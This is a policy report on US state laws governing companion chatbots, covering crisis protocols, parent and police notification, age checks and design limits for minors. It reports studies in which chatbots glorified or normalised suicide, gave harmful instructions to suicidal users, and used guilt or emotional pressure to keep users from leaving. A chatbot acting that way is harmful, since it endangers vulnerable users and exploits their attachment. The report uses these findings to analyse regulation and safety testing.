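| Georgia, SB 540 | May 2026; 1 July 2027 | "Reasonable methods" | Escalation for repeated or severe signs | Summary and yearly count online and in the app |
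| California, Adam's Law | 10 September 2026; crisis duties from 1 July 2027 | Operator judges whether a threat to a child is credible and imminent | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct line to a crisis service | Outline of the protocol online |

Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Washington also require a protocol that refers users to crisis services. According to MultiState, the laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and those in Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders.

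### Noticing the risk

New York's law (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting such thoughts in what the user writes. Hawaii's *S.B. No. 3001* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026) requires such methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm.

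Tobey and colleagues name only Oregon and Hawaii as referring to clinical evidence, but California's SB 243 also requires evidence-based measurement of suicidal ideation. This requirement is in the section on yearly reports, so an operator could argue that it governs how to count cases, not how to find them.

None of these three laws defines "evidence-based". In a clinic the phrase might mean a structured questionnaire, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. American mental health services accredited by the Joint Commission must screen every patient aged 12 or over with a validated tool, because patients often don't say what is wrong unless asked. A chatbot usually has to infer the risk from what the user types. It could ask screening questions, but Adam's Law requires operators to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child, so a cautious lawyer might advise against asking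 them.

Trained staff miss many people at risk of suicide too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them.

New York's and California's protocols respond to what a user "expresses", which suits explicit statements better than a series of hints. To test how much this matters, Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or making a meal from what is in the cupboard, and makes five remarks that are worrying only when taken together.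 One of the milder remarks is "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

Half of the test conversations had all five remarks in the 21st message, and the other half had them spread out, one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers had set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. Across more than 7,400 conversations, including controls with no worrying remarks, the six models scored as follows.

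| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Only one of the support workers changed their own expectations when the remarks were spread out, and only in one scenario. Peart and colleagues describe an earlier study that had a similar result for suicide risk alone. Three assistants intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time when the user's messages came in a single prompt, and 50.0% of the time when they came over five turns. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the user had said, which may explain part of the gap.

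The test has some weaknesses. Peart and colleagues reached the models directly, without the operator's instructions or safety filters that a finished product may add, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies, and Anthropic makes both it and the two models that performed best. One researcher graded 80 replies without knowing which version of the conversation they came from, and those grades closely matched Claude's, so favouritism is probably not the main reason Anthropic's models did best.

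None of the five remarks states a plan for suicide, so a chatbot that ignored all of them might still comply with New York's and California's laws.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suicidal crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. A detector that catches 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity) would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

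- Of the 1,500 people at risk, it finds 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the other 998,500, it wrongly flags 1%, which is 9,985 people.
- It raises 11,335 alerts in all, of which 1,350, or about 12%, are right.

Catching every person at risk would raise the share of alerts that are correct only to 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help much more, making about 57% of alerts correct. The share also depends on who uses the product. If 1% of a companion app's users were at risk, about 48% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

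OpenAI's figure is only a rough guide to the number of people at risk. It includes only people who wrote something explicit about suicide, not those who hinted or kept quiet, and some of the people included may have been in no immediate danger.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alert. Showing a hotline number to 9,985 people who do not need it will annoy some of them and perhaps confuse others, but this harm is small compared with the benefit of reaching 1,350 people who may need it. Cutting off those 9,985 people's conversations would be harder to defend, and telling their families or sending the police to their homes would be harder still. A protocol can therefore reasonably use a low threshold for a referral and a much higher one for anything that involves other people.

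### The reply and the referral

The laws also differ on what a chatbot may say after it detects suicidal ideation. Oregon's protocol must prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* covers content "encouraging, instructing, or normalizing" severe harm. New York's law requires operators to address suicidal ideation but specifies only detection and referral.

California's wording is broader and more awkward. An operator's protocol must prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and its yearly report must describe how it prohibits a response "about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this could push operators to have their chatbots display a hotline number and then refuse to discuss suicide. The legislature probably meant content that promotes suicide, which is the wording in Hawaii's version of the same reporting duty.

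In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested such replies from both companion apps and general-purpose assistants. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan.

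The simulated users held 20-turn conversations with three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"), Replika, and four general-purpose assistants. Ten runs of each combination produced 960 conversations. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless or acting as a substitute for professional care.

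The Character.AI therapist behaved harmfully five or more times in 92.5% of conversations, the bully in 86.7%, the best friend in 85.0% and Replika in 76.7%. Grok 4.3 was similar, at 82.5%. The figure was 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The two safest assistants still gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of their conversations.

Grok detected the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations, compared with 44.2–58.3% for the companion apps, but its replies were about as harmful as theirs. A law that requires only detection and a referral would not address this problem, because a chatbot can show the hotline number and then continue to agree that life is not worth living.

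The companion apps also did badly on crisis referrals, with coverage of 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the assistants. New York's and California's laws were already in force when Liao and colleagues did their work between May and July 2026. The figure does not prove a breach of either law, because the simulated users had Singaporean backgrounds and wrote partly in Singlish, the local variety of English, and operators may treat American users differently. But it does suggest that some of the products most clearly covered by these laws are far from reliably referring users in crisis to help.

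The scores should be treated with some caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful and protective behaviours, but not GPT-5.4's verdicts on the conversations. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and one of the assistants it judged, which could have biased the verdicts. The gap between 5.4% and 82.9% is probably too large for such bias to explain.

The form of the referral also varies. California and New York require a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Oregon requires contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis line. If the operator identifies a user as under 25, the chatbot may instead offer a youthline, an accredited service in which young people support their peers. Lines for Life runs Oregon's YouthLine and championed the law, according to its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps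 to Connect Teens*.

A referral helps only if the user follows it. The tests by Liao and colleagues and by Peart and colleagues cannot show whether users would, because they involved no real people in distress. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of these users, 24% gave long waits for support as a reason and 24% gave discomfort with talking to friends or family. A phone number may not be enough for some of them, because it refers them to the kind of help they could not get or did not want.

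In the same survey, 20% of users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% said one had given them harmful information about suicide. These are self-reports, and they do not separate the effect of a referral from that of the surrounding conversation. Still, they suggest that a protocol that ends the conversation as soon as it shows a helpline number could remove something people find useful.

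### When the user carries on

Many people will ignore the crisis line number and keep typing. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what further intervention the chatbot provides. Georgia requires "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators" but does not specify what they must involve or whom they should reach. Tobey and colleagues list Colorado as the third state with an escalation duty.

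Liao and colleagues' results support a duty of this kind, because the companion apps became more dangerous as the user came closer to acting. Replika averaged 6.0 instances of harmful behaviour when the user had no plan and 18.0 when the user had one. For the Character.AI best friend, the average rose from 10.6 to 21.2. In 170 of the 240 companion-app conversations in which the user had a plan (70.8%), the chatbot glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to it, or gave harmful instructions. By contrast, the share of GPT-5.5 conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Some of the increase in the companion apps may come from the grading model responding more strongly to explicit plans.

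Oregon's standard assumes that clinicians agree on what a chatbot should do next. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies. Their ratings agreed poorly because some put safety first and others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. Oregon lets injured users sue, so a court may have to choose between expert witnesses who disagree in the same way.

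California considered a much more specific rule in the PAUSE Act, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The bill would have required a warning the first time a user credibly expressed an intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such message within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to show only supportive messages and 988 contact details until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee linked the bill to lawsuits from families who blame chatbots for deaths. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author had its last scheduled Senate committee hearing cancelled on 26 June 2026.

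The bill's supporters cited crisis counselling research, which they said shows that a pause can interrupt brooding and reduce impulsive acts. A human reviewer could also correct many of the detector's mistakes. Requiring two flagged messages would prevent some false alarms, though probably fewer than it seems, because a user whose short story sets off the detector once is likely to set it off again as the story continues.

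The bill had two serious problems. It set no deadline for the moderator, so a person in crisis at night could have gone hours without the chatbot they usually confide in. The first warning also had to explain that another such message would suspend the conversation. This would give a lonely user who depends on the chatbot a good reason to hide the next suicidal thought, leaving fewer warning signs to detect.

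### Telling a parent

Adam's Law is the first of these California measures to involve parents. Under the text published by GovBuddy, an operator that allows children must give any child at risk a timely and clear referral. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child it is doing so, give the child a simple way to connect directly to 988 or a similar line from the device, or do both.

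An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, so some adults will also get the direct line.

The law lets an operator provide the direct line instead of notifying a parent when there is a credible threat, although the Office of Senator Padilla describes the notice as required. Many operators will probably choose the direct line, because a button to call 988 works whether or not the accounts are linked and doesn't require the operator to judge a family's situation. An earlier version was stricter. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs that the child was at substantial risk.

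Adam Raine's death illustrates the case for telling a parent. His parents allege that ChatGPT dissuaded him from confiding in them, and a message might have led them to step in. RAND's survey also found that most young people who ask a chatbot for advice about their feelings tell nobody, so the operator may be the only one who knows.

The argument against notifying parents is that a parent is sometimes the reason for the child's distress. Adam's Law therefore makes an exception when notice would risk serious harm to the child. But a company that has only a chat log may not know about violence at home, especially if the child has never mentioned it. The law also requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be told about signs of risk. This warning is fair to children, but it may lead some to say less.

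A second duty applies if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent where practicable, if it has not already done so. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a family that wants to know what happened. This later notice has no express exception for a child whom it would endanger, which matters most when the child survives and goes home.

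### Telling the police

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alerting a guardian, a contact the user has chosen or a crisis service from referring the user to the police. An alert mainly leads to care, while a police referral can turn the conversation into evidence. The crisis provisions of New York, California, Oregon, Georgia and Hawaii do not require operators to call the police, although Georgia's escalation procedures are undefined and could include it. Companies already call the police on their own initiative.

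Two recent cases show the risks of not reporting users to the police and of reporting them. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 Anthropic detected messages in which a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her for making written threats.

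The Tumbler Ridge case is the strongest argument for reporting, since an earlier call might have saved lives. It is a weaker guide to policy, because nobody outside the company knows how many other suspended accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Both cases also concerned threats to others. A suicidal person has threatened no one else and, in most cases, needs care more than investigation. Cheon and colleagues cite earlier social media research warning that automated detection of suicide risk can lead to confrontations with police or needless involuntary hospital stays.

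Users will presumably also trust a chatbot less, and be less open with it, if they learn that staff may read their conversations and pass them to the police. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to open up, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who believed that a human was operating it. If users stop talking about suicide, the rest of the protocol cannot help them.

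Therapists face the same conflict. They generally keep confidences but may break them when there is a serious, often imminent, threat to someone's life or safety. Cheon and colleagues use this rule as one model for AI companies, but note that a therapist has a professional duty of confidentiality and usually knows the patient, while a company has no such duty and uses software to screen conversations first.

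They also examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None disclosed the specific facts that determine whether a conversation goes to the police, or whether the user learns of it afterwards. Users therefore cannot know in advance what will stay private.

The base-rate example makes automatic referral to the police very hard to justify. If the police visited everyone that detector flagged, they would make more than seven visits to people who were not at risk for each visit to someone who was. Having a trained person review each case would improve the ratio, and so would limiting referrals to imminent danger to life. For suicide risk, connecting the user directly to a crisis service or a contact they chose in advance seems a better first step, with the police as a last resort when someone is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them.

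### What the public can learn

California and Oregon require operators to publish the details of their protocols. Georgia requires a plain-language summary on the website and inside the app, where more users will probably see it. Publication lets researchers and parents compare operators, and lets an attorney general check whether a company follows its own procedure.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will post data from the reports online. In Hawaii, operators send a similar report to the state's health department, and in Oregon and Georgia they publish the count themselves. Colorado requires a yearly report to the attorney general on the protocol.

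The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a protocol works. The operator in the base-rate example would report 11,335 referrals. A much worse detector, which found only 750 of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flagged 1.06% of everyone else, would produce almost the same total. To tell the two detectors apart, a regulator would need the number of users and an independent check of a sample of conversations, including some that the detector did not flag.

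The count also covers only how often the crisis line's number was shown. Operators could record how many people tapped a link to 988, which would be a first sign of whether people act on referrals. California and Hawaii do not require that figure, and operators could not add it because both states limit the report to the items listed in the law.

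## Design rules for children and checks on users' age

Crisis protocols take effect only once a child is already in trouble, so legislators have also tried to prevent that trouble by restricting how chatbots treat children in ordinary use. Ten of the twelve companion laws that Tobey and colleagues surveyed impose extra duties towards minors. The exceptions were Rhode Island's and New York's, but New York has since enacted some of the strictest rules in the country.

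The rules follow three models. Washington, Oregon, Georgia and Connecticut require operators to take precautions against listed kinds of behaviour. New York's 2026 law bans twelve features unless the operator has established that the user is an adult. California's Adam's Law bars its own list of behaviour and also requires risk assessments, default limits, parental controls and audits. All of these rules depend on operators being able to tell which users are children.

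### What chatbots say to teenagers

Most of the direct evidence comes from adults posing as children. For *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, adults spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI characters from accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

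For *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025), another campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Its researchers then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. They ran this larger test outside the ChatGPT app, so the 53% does not measure how often children's accounts receive harmful replies.

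Both groups were looking for failures, and their own staff decided what counted as harmful. Character.AI has since stopped open-ended chats for minors. The tests show that a teenager who went looking for this material in 2025 could find it quickly, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary teenager came across it.

The best evidence of manipulation comes from how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something else to tell them. One of the six, a wellbeing app, never did this, which suggests that companies can avoid it.

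In the same researchers' experiments, manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment. The participants were adults, so the size of the effect on children is unknown, but children are unlikely to resist these tactics better.

Much less is known about what years of such conversations do to a child. In its analysis of a bill parallel to Adam's Law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee conceded that the full effects on children of turning to chatbots instead of people "are unknown". Legislators can justify barring a chatbot from talking about sex with a 13-year-old without long-term studies, but limits on memory or praise are harder to justify without them because the harm would come from the relationship as a whole.

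### Precautions against listed behaviour

Washington's law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue with minors. It also requires such measures against manipulative techniques that draw a child into an emotional relationship or prolong one. The engrossed bill published by the Washington State Legislature gives eight examples:

- prompting the child to come back for emotional support or companionship
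- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the child to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
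- soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going

The fourth example is close to what De Freitas and colleagues measured. It is among the easiest to check because a tester can say goodbye a few hundred times and count the replies that fit it.

Oregon has a similar rule on goodbyes. It also bars rewards or affirmations meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise time on the app, whether or not they arrive on a variable schedule, the unpredictable pattern that keeps people playing slot machines. Chatbots there may not misrepresent their identity, capabilities or training data to a child.

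Oregon's rule on romance has a drafting weakness, because it lists simulated romantic interest, sexual innuendo and simulated dependence among statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. An operator could argue that its chatbot may flirt with a 15-year-old as long as it keeps disclosing that it is software. A court would probably reject this argument, because the list expressly includes romantic and sexual statements. Washington's law avoids the problem by naming romantic bonds directly.

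Georgia's law is somewhat narrower. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists it as protecting minors from "some manipulative features". The law also requires tools for parents.

"Reasonable measures" is a lenient standard. A language model's output varies and no filter catches everything, so an operator that has tested its product and fixed the problems it found should not break the law because of one bad reply. But nobody knows in advance how much testing is enough, and a court may not consider the question until after a child has been harmed. Still, an operator whose chatbot produced a harmful exchange every few minutes would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable.

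### The capability test that Connecticut dropped

Connecticut came close to adopting a much stricter rule. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), the committee version of SB 5 would have barred operators from giving a companion to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction, or putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

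The word "capable" mattered because a large language model can produce almost any text if a user pushes it hard enough. An operator with excellent safeguards could therefore have broken the law merely by letting a 17-year-old log in. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) argued that the test might effectively ban minors from using chatbots, especially as the bill's definition seemed to cover every general-purpose chatbot open to consumers. The law firm also expected free-speech challenges to the clause on users' beliefs.

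The test is not in the enacted law, although DLA Piper described it in May as part of the bill that the legislature had passed, and Tobey and colleagues repeated this in September. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) instead requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of behaviours very like Washington's. The enacted definition is also narrower, covering only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* confirms both changes.

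The industry-standards test has the opposite weakness. There is no settled standard for how a chatbot should talk to a lonely 14-year-old, and if operators write one, they will be setting their own legal duty. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law also prohibits "inappropriate emotional dependence" without defining it. But a company can comply with this version and still serve teenagers, which was very doubtful under the earlier one.

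### New York's twelve features

New York went further than any of these states. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) makes it unlawful to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to a user unless the operator has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A feature is unsafe if, at any point in an interaction, it does one of the following:

1. It suggests that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to experience human emotions.
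2. It states or implies that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. It presents output as the chatbot's personal opinions or makes emotional appeals.
4. It flatters the user or is sycophantic.
5. It raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.
6. It uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from more than twelve hours earlier or from any previous session.
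7. It deceives minors about the chatbot being a machine that is not sentient.
8. It simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation.
9. It endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or the abuse of drugs or alcohol.
10. It encourages the user to keep the conversations secret, to withdraw from others, or to avoid help from professionals or suitable adults.
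11. It optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.
12. It produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Items 9 to 12 resemble the other states' rules. The first eight go further, because together they remove most of what makes a chatbot feel like company, namely a persona, warmth and memory. Removing the features that create attachment addresses dependence more directly than regulating individual replies.

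The law has no "reasonable measures" standard. An operator could argue that one stray compliment is a malfunction rather than a "design feature", but the words "at any point" make that argument risky.

Two of the features could make it harder to protect a child. Some hints of distress, like those in Peart and colleagues' tests, call for a gentle suggestion of support. Item 5 seems to bar such a suggestion if the user asked only for help with an essay. Under item 6, a chatbot that learned yesterday that a girl had stopped eating could not take this into account today when she asks for a diet plan.

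The legislature probably intended neither result, and the attorney general can write rules that allow safety checks. Adam's Law addresses the memory problem in its text, because its limit on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

The New York law also has no exception for parental consent, so a mother cannot authorise her 17-year-old's study assistant to remember his anxiety about exams. A separate 2026 New York law bans companions for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's tracker.

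### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, in 2025. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but said he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", as quoted by the California Legislature. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure. They paused it after child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and the process, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Adam's Law builds on that proposal. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

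The law requires the operator to assess the risks a new or substantially modified chatbot poses to children before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests, say which outside research it consulted, and take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. It must also publish a child safety policy.

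For users under 18, the chaptered text on GovBuddy sets four defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into another.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who may reopen old conversations as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. An operator can apparently also leave memory on by default if it has effective guardrails, such as limits on long exchanges, to keep its safety measures from weakening. Few other provisions in any state address how safeguards weaken in long conversations.

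The daily limit also fixes the main weakness of break reminders, because pauses do not reset it. A child who has six 40-minute conversations a day would reach two hours and have to stop after the third. But the child could then switch to another company's app. If ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, as seems likely in California, using it for chemistry homework would count toward the two hours just as talking to an AI boyfriend would.

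The law lists fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Many match Washington's. The additions include claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and helping the child get around parental controls. The list expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Operators may not sell children's personal information or use it to target advertising in a chat.

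Independent audits begin by 1 January 2029 and recur every two years. Operators send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. The full report stays confidential even when the attorney general obtains it. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, so the audits may miss the products that most need them until then. When Liao and colleagues tested replies to suicidal users, these apps performed far worse than most general-purpose assistants.

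An operator can avoid nearly all of these duties by excluding children. It then only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so, as Eichen and Leong explain. This may be the cheapest choice for a small company, and if many make it, California will still end up with the outcome Newsom feared. Two advocacy groups that supported the bill, Children Now and Encode, urged the legislature to strengthen it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

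Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion chatbot laws seem to require no break reminders for children and to have no specific rule against sexually explicit content.

### How an operator learns a user's age

Most companion laws that protect minors apply these duties when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a child. Newer laws increasingly require the operator to find out whether a user is a child.

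| Law | Signed; children's rules in force | When the children's rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | 24 March 2026; 1 January 2027 | The operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 31 March 2026; 1 January 2027 | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Georgia, SB 540 | May 2026; 1 July 2027 | The operator must estimate age where this is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit features |
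| Connecticut, SB 5 | 27 May or 2 June 2026; 1 January 2027 | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | 29 May 2026; 1 January 2027 | The operator must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
| California, Adam's Law | 10 September 2026; mostly 1 July 2027 | The operator must determine every user's age or protect everyone |
| New York, S 9051-B | 28 October 2026; 1 January 2027 | The user is a minor, or the operator has not used an approved method to rule this out |

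Two dates appear for Connecticut because Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* gives the first and Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* gives the second.

**The knowledge standard.** If a rule applies only when an operator knows a user's age, the operator has a reason not to ask. Suppose a user types that she is nervous about starting ninth grade. In Washington, the operator could argue that it does not know her age because no employee has read the message. That argument is much weaker in Oregon and Connecticut, where the "reason to believe" standard may require operators to consider such clues, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. This standard does not require users to show identity documents, but it gives companies a reason to analyse users' conversations for clues about their age, which also intrudes on their privacy.

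**Estimation in Colorado and Georgia.** Colorado's duty applies to conversational services in general, while Georgia limits its duty based on the risk of sexual content. Eichen and Leong think Colorado's draft rules will accept largely the same estimation techniques as California's.

**California's device signal.** Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system collects a user's age when someone sets up an account. It then tells apps which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app's developer must request this signal when the user downloads and opens the app. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal, according to the California Legislature. One entry on a phone can therefore serve every app, without the chatbot company collecting a passport or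 face scan.

The signal depends on the age entered at setup, so apps on a parent's tablet may treat a child using it as an adult. A website opened in a browser may receive no signal. Its operator must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. The attorney general's proposed rules under that law would reject self-declared ages but accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor. A teenager could therefore face a stricter check on a chatbot's website than in its app.

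An operator that does not check users' ages may not loosen the default settings, including the two-hour limit, for any user until it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult.

Until the New York attorney general's rules are in force, an operator must check users' ages with a reasonable method that guards against evasion and keeps little information. It may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Immediately after the check, the operator must delete the information it collected, unless another law requires it to keep it.

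Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, objected that the bill set two conflicting standards. It defined a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, yet required operators to check every user's age. The final law keeps both provisions, but they are easier to reconcile than the memo suggests. An operator breaks the law if it skips the check, regardless of what it knows about users' ages. If it checks properly but wrongly concludes that a 17-year-old is an adult, it has a defence because it lacks actual knowledge.

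### Errors, evasion and privacy

Facial age estimation is fairly accurate on average, but its errors are too large to reliably separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best software was wrong by 3.1 years on average on a set of visa photographs, down from 4.3 years in 2014.

Operators can reduce the number of children who pass as adults by setting a higher threshold, for example by asking anyone who looks under 25 for further proof of age. Young adults must then either show a document or accept a child's version of the product. Pew Research Center found that they are also the adults most likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

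Many people get around the checks. After Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and some other online content in July 2025, some users of the chat platform Discord passed its face check with a video game character. Proton, which sells software that hides a user's location, reported that sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. Adults worried about their privacy may account for much of that rise, so the figure does not show how many children avoided the checks. New York's law protects anyone physically in the state, but if someone in Brooklyn uses location-hiding software to appear to be in Ohio, the operator may not realise that the law applies.

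Age checks can expose users' identity documents. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, including IDs sent in to appeal decisions about their age. A similar leak from a companion app would be worse if it connected a name and a face to conversations about sex or suicide. New York's deletion rule and anonymous option directly protect users against this risk. Laws that only require a "commercially reasonable" method leave more of that protection to the company and its contractors.

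*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a less burdensome alternative. Parents would switch on a "child flag" when setting up a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. This would not require adults to prove their age or chatbot companies to collect extra data. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes age checks for all users.

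California's signal already works in much the same way, except that it covers every account, not only those a parent has flagged. This matters for the children at greatest risk, because a voluntary flag protects only those whose parents know about it and use it. California's version probably keeps most of the privacy benefit while leaving fewer children unprotected, although neither approach would stop a child who borrows an adult's phone.

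### How tight the limits should be

Supporters of strict rules argue that the danger is already clear enough to act on. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, cited Adam Raine's death and said lawmakers could not tell parents they were taking children's safety seriously unless they acted. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists simulated companionship first among the features to remove. The charity's founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the country's strongest on children's AI safety, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

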